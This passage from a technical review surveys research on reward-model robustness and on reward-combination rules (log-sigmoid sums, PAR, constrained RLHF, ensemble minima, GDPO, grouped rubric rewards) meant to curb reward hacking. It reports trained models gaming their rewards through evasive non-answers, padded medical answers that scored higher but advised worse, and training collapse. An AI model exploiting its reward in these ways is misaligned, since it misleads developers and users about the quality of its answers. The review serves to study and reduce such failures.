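Some attributes cannot be edited separately without changing something else about the response. For example, a solution to a maths problem contradicts itself if only the steps or only the final answer is correct. Suppose a reward model gives one point for correct steps and one for a correct answer, and subtracts half a point for a contradiction. A solution then scores 0 with neither correct, 0.5 with only one correct and 2 with both correct. The second difference is +1, entirely because of the penalty for contradiction. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal single-attribute edits of text intractable and uses language-model rewrites as approximations.

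### No published test of interactions

Searches of preprints found no published second-difference test on a language-model reward model. These searches were less thorough than a full literature review and could have missed a test published under another name. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, shows that researchers working on reward models and evaluation metrics use different terms for the same methods, and that fewer than 10% of their citations are to the other field.

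*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) has the nearest design, though it studies language models' answers instead of rewards. It varies a system instruction and four features of the user's prompt, each with two settings, and records whether the answers are factual and whether they defer to the user. Its logistic regression includes an interaction term between the instruction and each feature. The settings are coded as −1 and +1, so a second difference in log-odds is four times the corresponding interaction coefficient. The uncertainty estimates account for the same question appearing in several versions. A test of a reward model could use the same regression with the score as the outcome, but would need terms for pairs of response attributes.

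DynaCF already generates some of the necessary texts. Its rules for mathematics neutralise tone, remove introductory phrases and simplify formatting, first separately and then all together. If a reward is additive across these features, the signed change in reward from the combined edit should equal the sum of the three separate changes. A difference would indicate an interaction, but only among irrelevant attributes, and it would not show which pair interacts.

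Researchers have applied single edits to film reviews, answers to general questions and medical answers, the last scored with three rubric rewards. Adding a second attribute to any of these tests would require four versions of each text instead of two. Having people rate all four versions would be more work, but without their ratings a second difference describes the reward model and doesn't show whether it is wrong.

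### Searching for failures

All the tests so far edit an attribute that someone chose in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, instead use the reward model's scores to search for mistakes. To find good responses that score too low, they start with a language model trained to write good responses. At each step they take its five most probable next tokens and choose mainly the one that gives the unfinished response the lowest reward, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. If the finished response scores below a known bad response to the same prompt, they have found a mistake. To find bad responses that score too high, they train a language model on reversed preferences and look for tokens that raise the reward.

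The experiments tested reward models built on Mistral 7B with two safety datasets, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data and PKU BeaverTails. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether good responses were still good and bad ones still bad. Random edits and edits to named attributes found bad responses that scored too high, but not good responses that scored too low, which the guided search found.

In one example, a user asks how to attack a financial institution and profit from the panic. A refusal with erratic capitals and misspellings scored −1.21, while an answer that suggested flooding the trading system with fake orders scored 2.08. The ranking is clearly wrong, but the cause is unclear because the two responses differ in so many ways. Rescoring the refusal with normal spelling would help identify it. If the score rose above 2.08, an irrelevant attribute would explain the failure. If it stayed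 low, the reward model might not be rewarding refusals at all. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their search finds failures but not their causes.

They repair the reward model by adding the failures to the training data with the correct preference and retraining from scratch. To limit the work, they search for variants of only the 5% of pairs on which the reward model is most confident, which increases the training data by about 10%. To test sensitivity to irrelevant attributes, they add padding, capitals, repeated phrases and misspellings to preferred responses and count how often these then score below the rejected responses. The repaired models were more robust on average, but slightly less robust to capitals.

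The repair reduced accuracy on ordinary pairs only slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on the Anthropic data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the PKU data. With 512 test pairs in each case, these drops amount to about three and nine pairs. Retraining on all the data was essential, however. When the researchers trained the original PKU reward model further on the corrected failures alone, its accuracy dropped to 51.51%, barely better than guessing.

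A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that a reward model has none. Pathmanathan and Huang considered only five tokens at each step. Raising this to ten or more uncovered more bad responses with high scores, but the text was less readable. They don't claim that the repaired models are robust to every kind of change.

Training searches far more widely than a test does, and it can change several attributes at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a study by Beigi and colleagues in which a language model trained to exploit only one of two biases, length or sycophancy, also increased the other. Training can also make a failure common that was too rare for a test to find. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the starting model's responses contains a trick that raises the reward by 5 points without improving the answer. A test on 300 ordinary responses has a 97% chance of missing it. But if the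 KL penalty has β = 0.5, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of the trick by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and 69% of the trained model's responses contain it. Developers would be much more likely to catch the trick if they repeated the edits on responses sampled at intervals during training.

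## Training experiments with saturating, thresholded and worst-case rewards

In the last example, a trick worth 5 points spread from 1 in 10,000 responses to 69% of them, because training kept rewarding higher scores at the same rate. If the combination rule had limited the trick's gain to 1 point, an ideally trained model would use it in only 0.07% of responses. Several teams have trained language models with such rules. Most of the rules keep a separate score for each attribute but add less reward for raising a score that is already high.

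### The log-sigmoid sum

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived such a rule from a goal: the trained model's responses should be good on every property that the developers measure. For a single property, let p(y) be the probability that response y is good. If the starting model π₀ generated responses and discarded the ones that weren't good, the probability of each remaining response would be proportional to π₀(y) · p(y). An exponent controls how strongly training favours good responses, so the target is proportional to

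π₀(y) · p(y)^(1/β).

RLHF with a KL penalty ideally produces a distribution proportional to π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/β), where u is the reward. The two match when u(y) = log p(y).

Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p(y) that response y is good is sigmoid(r(y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. The reward is the logarithm of this probability. Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and subtracting r_ref removes that constant. Otherwise, the constant would change how much a given increase in score raises the reward, because the log-sigmoid curve is steep for low scores and nearly flat for high ones.

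With several properties, the target depends on the probability that a response is good on all of them, which separate reward models can't supply. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgements on different properties are independent. The probability of passing them all is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

u(y) = Σ log sigmoid(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ,ref).

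A halo effect would break this assumption, because someone who finds a response helpful may be more likely to call it harmless. If people judge a response helpful half the time and harmless half the time, the probability that they judge it both helpful and harmless could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, but the formula gives 25%.

Their numerical example compares two responses on properties A and B.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
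|---|---|---|
| Probability of being good on A | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Probability of being good on B | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of raw scores, relative to the references | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.21 | −0.81 |
| Product of the probabilities | 0.81 | 0.45 |

At β = 1, training on the raw sum leaves the relative probability of the two responses unchanged. Training on the log-sigmoid sum multiplies the probability of Response 1 relative to Response 2 by about 1.8. Assuming that the judgements are independent has little effect on this result, since any other relationship between them would give a factor between about 1.8 and 2.0.

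The log-sigmoid sum and the raw sum are both additive across attributes, and the exponential of each, which governs the trained model's probabilities, is a product and therefore supermodular. They differ in that each factor in the log-sigmoid product is a probability, which can't exceed 1. However good Response 2 becomes on B, its product can't rise above 0.45, whereas under the raw sum a high enough score on B can make up for any failure on A. The slope of the log-sigmoid curve is 1 − p, so for Response 2 a small rise in the raw score on A adds 55 times as much reward as the same rise on B.

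Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a very small version of Google's PaLM 2, with 220-million-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they trained for one property at a time, a larger reward model and a prompted language model both rated training with the transformed reward above training with the raw one at every distance from the starting model. The transformed reward also made the model less likely to use two shortcuts, writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

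For helpfulness and harmlessness together, they compared the log-sigmoid sum with the best of nine weighted sums. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The log-sigmoid sum won more often, and its responses had more similar scores on the two properties. This measure somewhat favours the log-sigmoid sum, which was derived from a similar goal. The reference scores were also essential, because without them the log-sigmoid curve did worse than the raw reward in a test on helpfulness.

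### Steeper below a threshold

A year later, *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) took a similar curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a good such as bread, which is enormously valuable to someone who has none and adds almost nothing for someone who has plenty. In the version that performed best on the paper's validation data, a score r becomes 2r below a threshold of zero and log(r + 1) above it. Scores of −2, 0, 1 and 3 become −4, 0, 0.69 and 1.39. The curve keeps flattening above the threshold but has no ceiling.

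They applied the curve to the harmlessness score only and added the unchanged helpfulness score. They trained one copy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on this reward and another on a plain sum of the two scores. A larger Gemma model compared the two models' answers. Excluding ties, it preferred the model trained on the transformed reward in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, though 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. The model trained on the plain sum exploited both scores. When a user asked for hot dog toppings, it suggested none, wished the user a great day and said it was not a doctor.

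Maura-Rivero and colleagues also removed each half of the curve in turn. The percentages show how often the judge preferred each version to the plain sum, with each tie counting as half a win.

| Slope below the threshold | Shape above the threshold | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Logarithm | 61% | 52% |
| 1 | Logarithm | 57% | 27% |
| 2 | Straight line | 57% | 59% |

Flattening the top of the curve had a modest effect, raising harmlessness by four points and lowering helpfulness by seven. The steeper slope at the bottom mattered much more. Without it, the model often gave evasive answers, which is puzzling because that version rewards harmlessness less than the plain sum does. Variation between training runs may explain part of this. The comparison with the plain sum is also uneven, because the researchers tuned the curve but weighted the two scores equally in the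 sum. A sum with more weight on harmlessness might have produced some of the same gain.

### Bounding a single score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, applied a curve to one overall score, so their experiments test saturation but not interaction between attributes. They recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r is the new response's score and r_ref is the score of a response from the starting model. The reward is therefore the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the new response to the starting model's.

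Most of Fu and colleagues' experiments use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO that trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. They argue that very large rewards make this prediction harder, and that the critic's errors then cause excessive updates. In training runs on Gemma2-2B, capping the reward lowered the final score from the reward model but raised the share of responses that a language-model judge preferred to the starting model's. The preference probabilities implied by the reward model's scores followed the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 but were unreliable above that.

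Curves centred on a reference score did better than the same curves without one, because training with a reference score began where the slope was steepest. A sigmoid shifted to the right, which rises slowly at first and then abruptly, led to lower win rates early in training and reward hacking later.

The table shows win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, after one pass through the training data. The win rates are adjusted for response length.

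| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
| Score from a reward model with averaged weights (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score (PAR) | 70.8% |

The clipped reward is bounded at any given moment, but its bounds move with a running average of the model's scores. As the scores rise, so does the ceiling, which may be why clipping failed. Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid rule prevented the collapse seen with the raw score, but the model ended up about as good as it was at the start. It may not have improved because the log-sigmoid curve has a ceiling but no floor, so a bad response can still receive a large negative reward and disturb the critic. The test used only one score, so it doesn't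 show how well the rule combines several.

In a second pass through the data, win rates fell for WARM and for the rescaled score but stayed high for PAR. PAR also prevented collapses on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but had little effect on Qwen3-4B, which was stable without it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main benefit is keeping quality near its peak for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right time.

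### Holding each score near a threshold

Developers can also measure where each score stops being a useful guide and try to hold it there. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach while training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched the real next line, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity was used in place of human ratings.

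They first trained on one reward at a time. The evaluation score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. They call the turning point the proxy point. To allow for correlation between the two rewards, they also fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both and used its highest point to set the thresholds. These thresholds differed from the separate proxy points and worked better.

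Training then aims to keep the model as close as possible to the starting model while making the average of each reward equal its threshold. Each reward has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which changes during training. When the average is below the threshold, the weight rises and training pushes the reward up. When the average is above the threshold, the weight falls, and if it becomes negative, training pushes the reward back down.

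This method and a version that treats the thresholds as minimums both did better than PPO with a fixed weighted sum. The version with minimums did slightly worse than the first, perhaps because its intent score kept rising past the proxy point. Setting the thresholds 10% lower or 10% higher gave worse results. A fixed penalty for squared distance from the thresholds also did worse than either constrained method, so the results depended on how training used the thresholds as well as on their values.

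Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs to find the thresholds and ten to find the weights for the fixed weighted sum. They also tried a search procedure that adjusts the thresholds during a single, longer run, which performed well with much less computation. All of these procedures need repeated access to the evaluation score, which was also the measure of success, and this would be expensive if the score came from human ratings. The experiments covered only two rewards and a small model.

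At any moment, this method scores each response with a weighted sum, so a high score on one attribute can still offset a low score on another. The thresholds apply to averages over many responses. An average harmlessness score of 0.9 could mean that every response scores 0.9, or that one in ten scores 0 and the rest score 1, and these outcomes are very different for a property such as safety.

Later work has mostly addressed the unstable multipliers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) finds that the multipliers respond too slowly when a smooth function keeps them between −1 and 1, and replaces that function with clipping. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual guarantees hold only for an average of the models produced during training, which developers can't compute for a large model. It instead uses a fixed penalty that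 applies only when the expected harm exceeds a limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers but changes the updates so that a guarantee covers the final model.

### The lowest score in an ensemble

Another approach is to train several reward models on the same preferences and use the lowest of their scores. Suppose three reward models give an honest answer 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8, and give an answer containing a trick 4.5, 4.0 and 0.5. Averaging the scores ranks the answer with the trick higher, 3.0 to 2.0, but taking the minimum ranks the honest answer higher, 1.8 to 0.5.

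Coste and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested conservative rules of this kind. They explain that researchers often study overoptimisation by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model supplies the preferences for training smaller reward models, and researchers then use it to check whether a language model trained against those smaller models has really improved. With PPO, the conservative rules always reduced overoptimisation and did better than a single reward model. Adding a small KL penalty prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance.

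The minimum is supermodular in the scores it combines, but here those scores are several estimates of the same quality. The experiment therefore shows that a worst-case rule can protect against disagreement between reward models, but not what would happen if developers took the minimum of different qualities such as accuracy, safety and brevity. Protection also depends on the reward models making different mistakes. If the trick in the example fooled all three models and the last score were 3.5, using the minimum would reward the trick too. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that shared errors persist in ensembles.

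The scores also need a common zero point. Reward models trained with Bradley–Terry can each have a different arbitrary offset for every prompt, so a model whose scores were all 3 points lower than the others' would always supply the minimum. Subtracting each model's score for a reference response would solve this.

### Normalising each score separately

The training algorithm can change how much each score counts, even when the rule for combining the scores is fixed. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual practice of adding the scores and then applying GRPO. Its alternative subtracts the group average from each score and divides by that score's standard deviation before adding the results. It then rescales the advantages across the batch.

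Suppose a group of four answers to a maths problem has one that is correct but too long, two that are short but wrong, and one that is wrong and too long. The advantages before the final rescaling are as follows.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Sum, then normalise | Normalise, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

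Ordinary GRPO treats the first three answers alike. Separate normalisation favours the correct one, because correctness is rarer in this group and so has a smaller standard deviation. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding the scores before normalising discards all information except the weighted sum, whereas normalising each score first usually doesn't. One exception is a group of three answers that each total 1, two from one pass-or-fail score and one from the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that these answers would receive non-zero advantages under their method, but with equal weights the non-zero advantages from the two scores cancel exactly.

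Within a group, this method is still a weighted sum, with each weight divided by that score's standard deviation. The attributes therefore don't interact, and a high score on one can still make up for a low score on another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, points out that an attempt with a safety violation can still receive a positive advantage if it performs well enough on the task.

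Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on software tool calling. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, separate normalisation raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. They also trained three models to answer mathematics problems correctly and to stay within 4,000 tokens. Across five benchmarks, separate normalisation gave higher accuracy in 10 of the 15 comparisons, lower accuracy in four and the same in one. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15.

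The easier goal, brevity, still dominated. Models learned to be brief within about 100 steps but lost some accuracy, and halving the weight on length changed little. Liu and colleagues then gated the length reward, so that a response earned it only if the answer was correct. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

| Length reward | Normalisation | Correct | Too long |
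|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Separate | After adding | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate | Before adding | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gated | After adding | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gated | Before adding | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate and separate normalisation each raised accuracy by about three to five points, but only the model trained with both did better than the model before training. The gated models also wrote many more overlong answers, so some of their gain may come from longer reasoning.

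A fixed correction may not suit all of training, because scores stop improving at different times. *SAW* (2026) found that in one tool-use task, correctness levelled off early while formatting was still changing. *SAW* adjusts the weights during training.

### The cap, balance or slower training

These methods could help for different reasons. A cap may remove the incentive to raise scores beyond the range where the reward model is reliable. A saturating curve on each attribute's score may shift training toward the weakest attribute. Or the altered reward may produce smaller updates, so the model has changed less by the time researchers test it.

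Some evidence suggests that the benefit comes from smaller updates. Fu and colleagues found that a KL penalty ten times stronger had much the same effect as a lower ceiling, and PAR's limited effect on peak quality fits this explanation. But smaller updates can't explain the whole benefit, because Wang and colleagues found that their transformed reward did better than the raw one when both models had moved equally far from the starting model.

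A cap also changes the ideal result of training. For example, a reward model might prefer two responses to the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. At the KL coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used in their main experiments, the ideal result under PAR multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by about 6, compared with about 10²⁰⁰ under the raw score.

GRPO can undo much of this, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If three responses in a group have a PAR reward of 0.990 and one has 0.999, training favours the fourth as strongly as if it were far better. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes this division as an adaptive step size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a bounded bonus for prediction dominated the training of AI agents. When the researchers varied the bonus tenfold,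 the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and training collapsed each time.

PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended at about 62% with PAR. With Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was slightly higher with the raw score (84%) than with PAR (81%). Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO's lack of a critic, but its normalisation could also be responsible.

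The clearest evidence for balance comes from best-of-N selection, which doesn't update the model and so can't benefit from slower updates. The log-sigmoid curve preserves the ranking of responses on a single attribute, so it wouldn't change which one is selected. With two attributes, Wang and colleagues found that it more often selected responses above the median on both than the best weighted sum did. It also did better in RLHF when the model had barely moved from its starting point and had little opportunity for reward hacking. Its advantage grew as the model moved further, which suggests that the cap was then helping as well.

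Normalising each score separately works differently, by changing the scores' weights in the sum. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared normalising before adding with adding before normalising. It kept the overall size of the advantages the same, so update size can't explain the difference in results. Accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation and drifted down without it, because the score with the larger spread dominated the sum. Neither method used a cap or a preference for balanced responses.

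Wang and colleagues observed balance without supermodularity in the reward, since their rule has a second difference of zero. To test whether interaction adds anything, researchers could train the same model separately under three rules, which are a cap on the total, a separate cap on each attribute, and the minimum of the capped scores. When both scores can reach their caps, these rules have negative, zero and positive second differences respectively. Comparing the trained models at equal distances from the starting model, using a measure that doesn't favour balance, would help separate the effect of interaction from the effect of slower training.

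## Training experiments with criteria that must hold together

Most training experiments that deliberately make attributes interact use rubrics, and rubrics often already describe an interaction. Gunjal and colleagues told the language model that wrote their rubrics to label a criterion essential if its "omission invalidates the response". But under their weighted sum, meeting two important criteria more than made up for omitting an essential one. Later teams have tried rules that give credit for some criteria only when others are met.

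### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the September 2026 study of medical rubrics, has the most detailed comparison of such rules. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection of prompts with rubrics of roughly 30 criteria each. The language model Doubao-mini marked each criterion as met or not, and the weighted sum of its verdicts became the reward. The researchers trained with GRPO for 300 steps, using eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They repeated the main training runs with three random seeds.

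They then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and computed two scores out of 100. The rubric coverage score uses detailed criteria for each conversation, similar to the training rubrics. The appropriateness score uses a separate set of physicians' criteria that were not used in training. These measure whether the response makes the right decision for the user, for example whether an emergency referral is clear and easy to find. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets of criteria.

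Training on the weighted sum raised the 4B model's rubric coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The 4B model's answers grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters, and in one emergency case the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues reported a similar reversal earlier in 2026 and blamed rubrics that leave out important failures.

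The fall in appropriateness doesn't depend on one set of criteria. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared pairs of medical answers without any rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of the pairs it could decide. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different company, preferred it in 94%.

Part of the problem may be that the model learned to write answers that score well with its training judge. The researchers also graded the answers with Doubao-lite, a model related to that judge. The share of the physicians' criteria on which Doubao-lite passed an answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% afterwards. Appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points when Doubao-lite did the grading.

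### Paying for groups of criteria

The researchers' alternative, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each prompt into between two and five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding what the patient should do next. Let qᵢ be 1 if the response complies with criterion i and 0 if it does not. For a behaviour to avoid, complying means avoiding it. With K groups, the reward is

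R = (W₁G₁ + … + WₖGₖ) / (W₁ + … + Wₖ), with k = K,

where each G is the product of the qᵢ in its group and each W is the sum of the absolute weights of the group's criteria. A group therefore earns its whole weight if all its criteria hold and nothing otherwise.

This changes what a model gains by improving on one criterion. Suppose the model meets each criterion i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The average reward then rises with pᵢ at the rate

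(the group's share of the total weight) × (the probability that every other criterion in the group holds).

For example, a group might have 40% of the total weight and three equally weighted criteria, which the model meets 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. Under a weighted sum, a ten-point improvement on any of them raises the average reward by 0.013. Under the grouped rule, the same improvement adds only 0.010 on the first criterion but 0.029 on the third, because the model meets the first two together 72% of the time. The grouped rule therefore favors improving the weakest criterion in the group, but even that adds little if the others are also weak.

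The full method adds a failure clause to each group, a condition under which the group earns nothing whatever else the answer contains. One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. A language model sorted its 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Examples of what makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | Doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation, or presents the situation as non-urgent |
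| Possible causes | 118 | Gives only harmless explanations, or states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | Doesn't mention CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon |

The formula is monotone and supermodular in the qᵢ. Two criteria in the same group are complements, and two in different groups have a second difference of zero. A failure clause is one more condition in its group's product, so adding it preserves both properties. The judge's verdicts may not have these properties, because they may not follow the formula exactly. During training, the judge read a written description of each group and returned a single verdict, and no program multiplied separate verdicts.

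Success in some groups also can still make up for failure in another. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency after the car accident but satisfies the other three groups still earns 174 of the 233 points, or 75%.

### How edits change each reward before training

Before looking at trained models, the researchers checked which changes to an answer each reward would encourage. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts and recorded the average change in reward, on a scale of 0 to 100.

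| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The weighted sum rewards an answer for mentioning something without explaining it, and grouping the criteria removes that reward. Grouping does little to discourage the needless test, because no criterion forbids it, but the full method penalizes the test.

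Deleting the key advice lowers the score only slightly under all three rewards. A grouped rule should in principle lower it a lot, since an answer that loses one criterion loses the whole group's weight. This probably didn't happen because the untrained model seldom completed a group, so its answers usually had no group weight to lose. At the start of training, then, grouping mainly removes the incentive to pad an answer and does little to discourage deleting its most important advice.

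### Which changes restored appropriateness

The researchers then trained the 4B model again with different rewards. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, one extra criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
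| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Full method without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Full method with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Full method with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 points, about a third of the loss. All three grouped runs finished with higher scores than all three weighted-sum runs, which would happen 1 time in 20 if the two rewards were equivalent. With the 8B model, the weighted sum reached 29.5, the grouped criteria about 41, the full method 45.8 and the overall rating 47.6. Removing the failure clauses lowered the 4B model's score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

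Halving the maximum response length made the answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged. When the researchers limited both models to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the full method's medical answers over the weighted sum's in 83% of the pairs it could decide.

Changing the weights did not help either. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, removed the weights of duplicate and formatting criteria, and penalised needless tests. A larger change might still have helped. In the earlier example of ten criteria and a budget of ten, the critical criterion had to be worth more than four easy ones before meeting it was worthwhile, so tripling its weight would have failed there too.

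It did help to add a criterion requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Under the weighted sum, this improved appropriateness almost as much as grouping did, and adding it to the full method raised appropriateness to 43.1. Measuring more of what matters therefore also reduces the collapse, so the combination rule is not its only cause. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it closely resembles the physicians' criteria used in the test. It was also hard to judge. In a sample of the training judge's verdicts that the untrained model's answer failed the criterion, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 52% as unwarranted.

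With the weighted sum, a KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. At β = 0.04, the weighted sum scored 49.3 for appropriateness and 28.4 for rubric coverage. The full method worked well with a weaker penalty. At β = 0.01, it scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for rubric coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. The researchers had predicted that their method would lead by at least 5 points of appropriateness at β = 0.04, but it led by 4.3.

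Supervised fine-tuning on a published set of good responses did better in medicine than any of these rewards. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched the full method's rubric coverage score of about 35. Each response in the set had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so using rubrics to select training examples did not cause the collapse that reinforcement learning did. But fine-tuning hurt performance in other subjects. It lowered the 8B model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, by 12 points, whereas the weighted sum and the full method each raised it by about 7.

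### Too little signal and too much material

Putting every criterion in one group prevents compensation across groups, but it weakens the learning signal. In about two-thirds of the sets of eight responses, all eight received the same reward, so those sets gave GRPO no learning signal. The model still reached the same appropriateness as with several groups, but its rubric coverage was 1.5 points lower.

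With several groups, training still lowered appropriateness, but more slowly. The researchers trained new copies of the models and tested them every 50 steps on 300 prompts. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. Under the full method, it was still 50.3 after 50 steps and ended at 35.3.

The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the sum across groups, which still rewards added material. The full method's answers averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times the length of the untrained model's. In a small comparison of 35 medical prompts, appending relevant but unrequested material raised the full method's reward by 48.8 points and the weighted sum's by 41.4. A conjunctive rule could explain this, because a long addition may supply the last missing criterion in several groups at once. The rule discourages isolated fragments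 but can strongly encourage thoroughness the user didn't ask for.

### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers also trained separate models for three other subjects. To compare results across subjects, they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade answers to 200 prompts per subject on four general criteria: answering the main request first, fitting the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the average change in grade from the untrained 4B model over three runs.

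| Subject | Untrained score | Change under weighted sum | Change under full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, grouping the original criteria or giving them one overall rating worked about as well as the full method. In science, neither gained more than 3.2 points over the weighted sum, while the full method gained 7.5 on average. The full method also rewrites the criteria, so most of its benefit in science seems to come from combining grouping with rewriting.

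The subjects' criteria also differ, in that many medical criteria reward an answer for mentioning something, while a typical science criterion requires a specific derivation. Naming an item left the science reward unchanged in 195 of 300 tests. The science reward still rose when an answer gained substantial unrequested material, which may explain the smaller collapse. But the writing reward also rose for such material, and writing improved, which the researchers don't explain. They also can't separate the effect of the subject from that of its rubric's form, since the science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria and the others 27 to 32.

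Human readers might disagree about whether the science model got worse. In 300 comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the model trained on the weighted sum 262 times, apparently because its answers were more complete. GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model.

With the 4B model, the full method averaged 46.9 across seven benchmarks in the four subjects, and the weighted sum averaged 45.6. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.2 to 2.4 points. The full method did slightly worse than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature. An answer that lists every known method is useful there, so rewarding each item separately is closer to what the user wants.

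### Strict conjunction, partial credit and one overall rating

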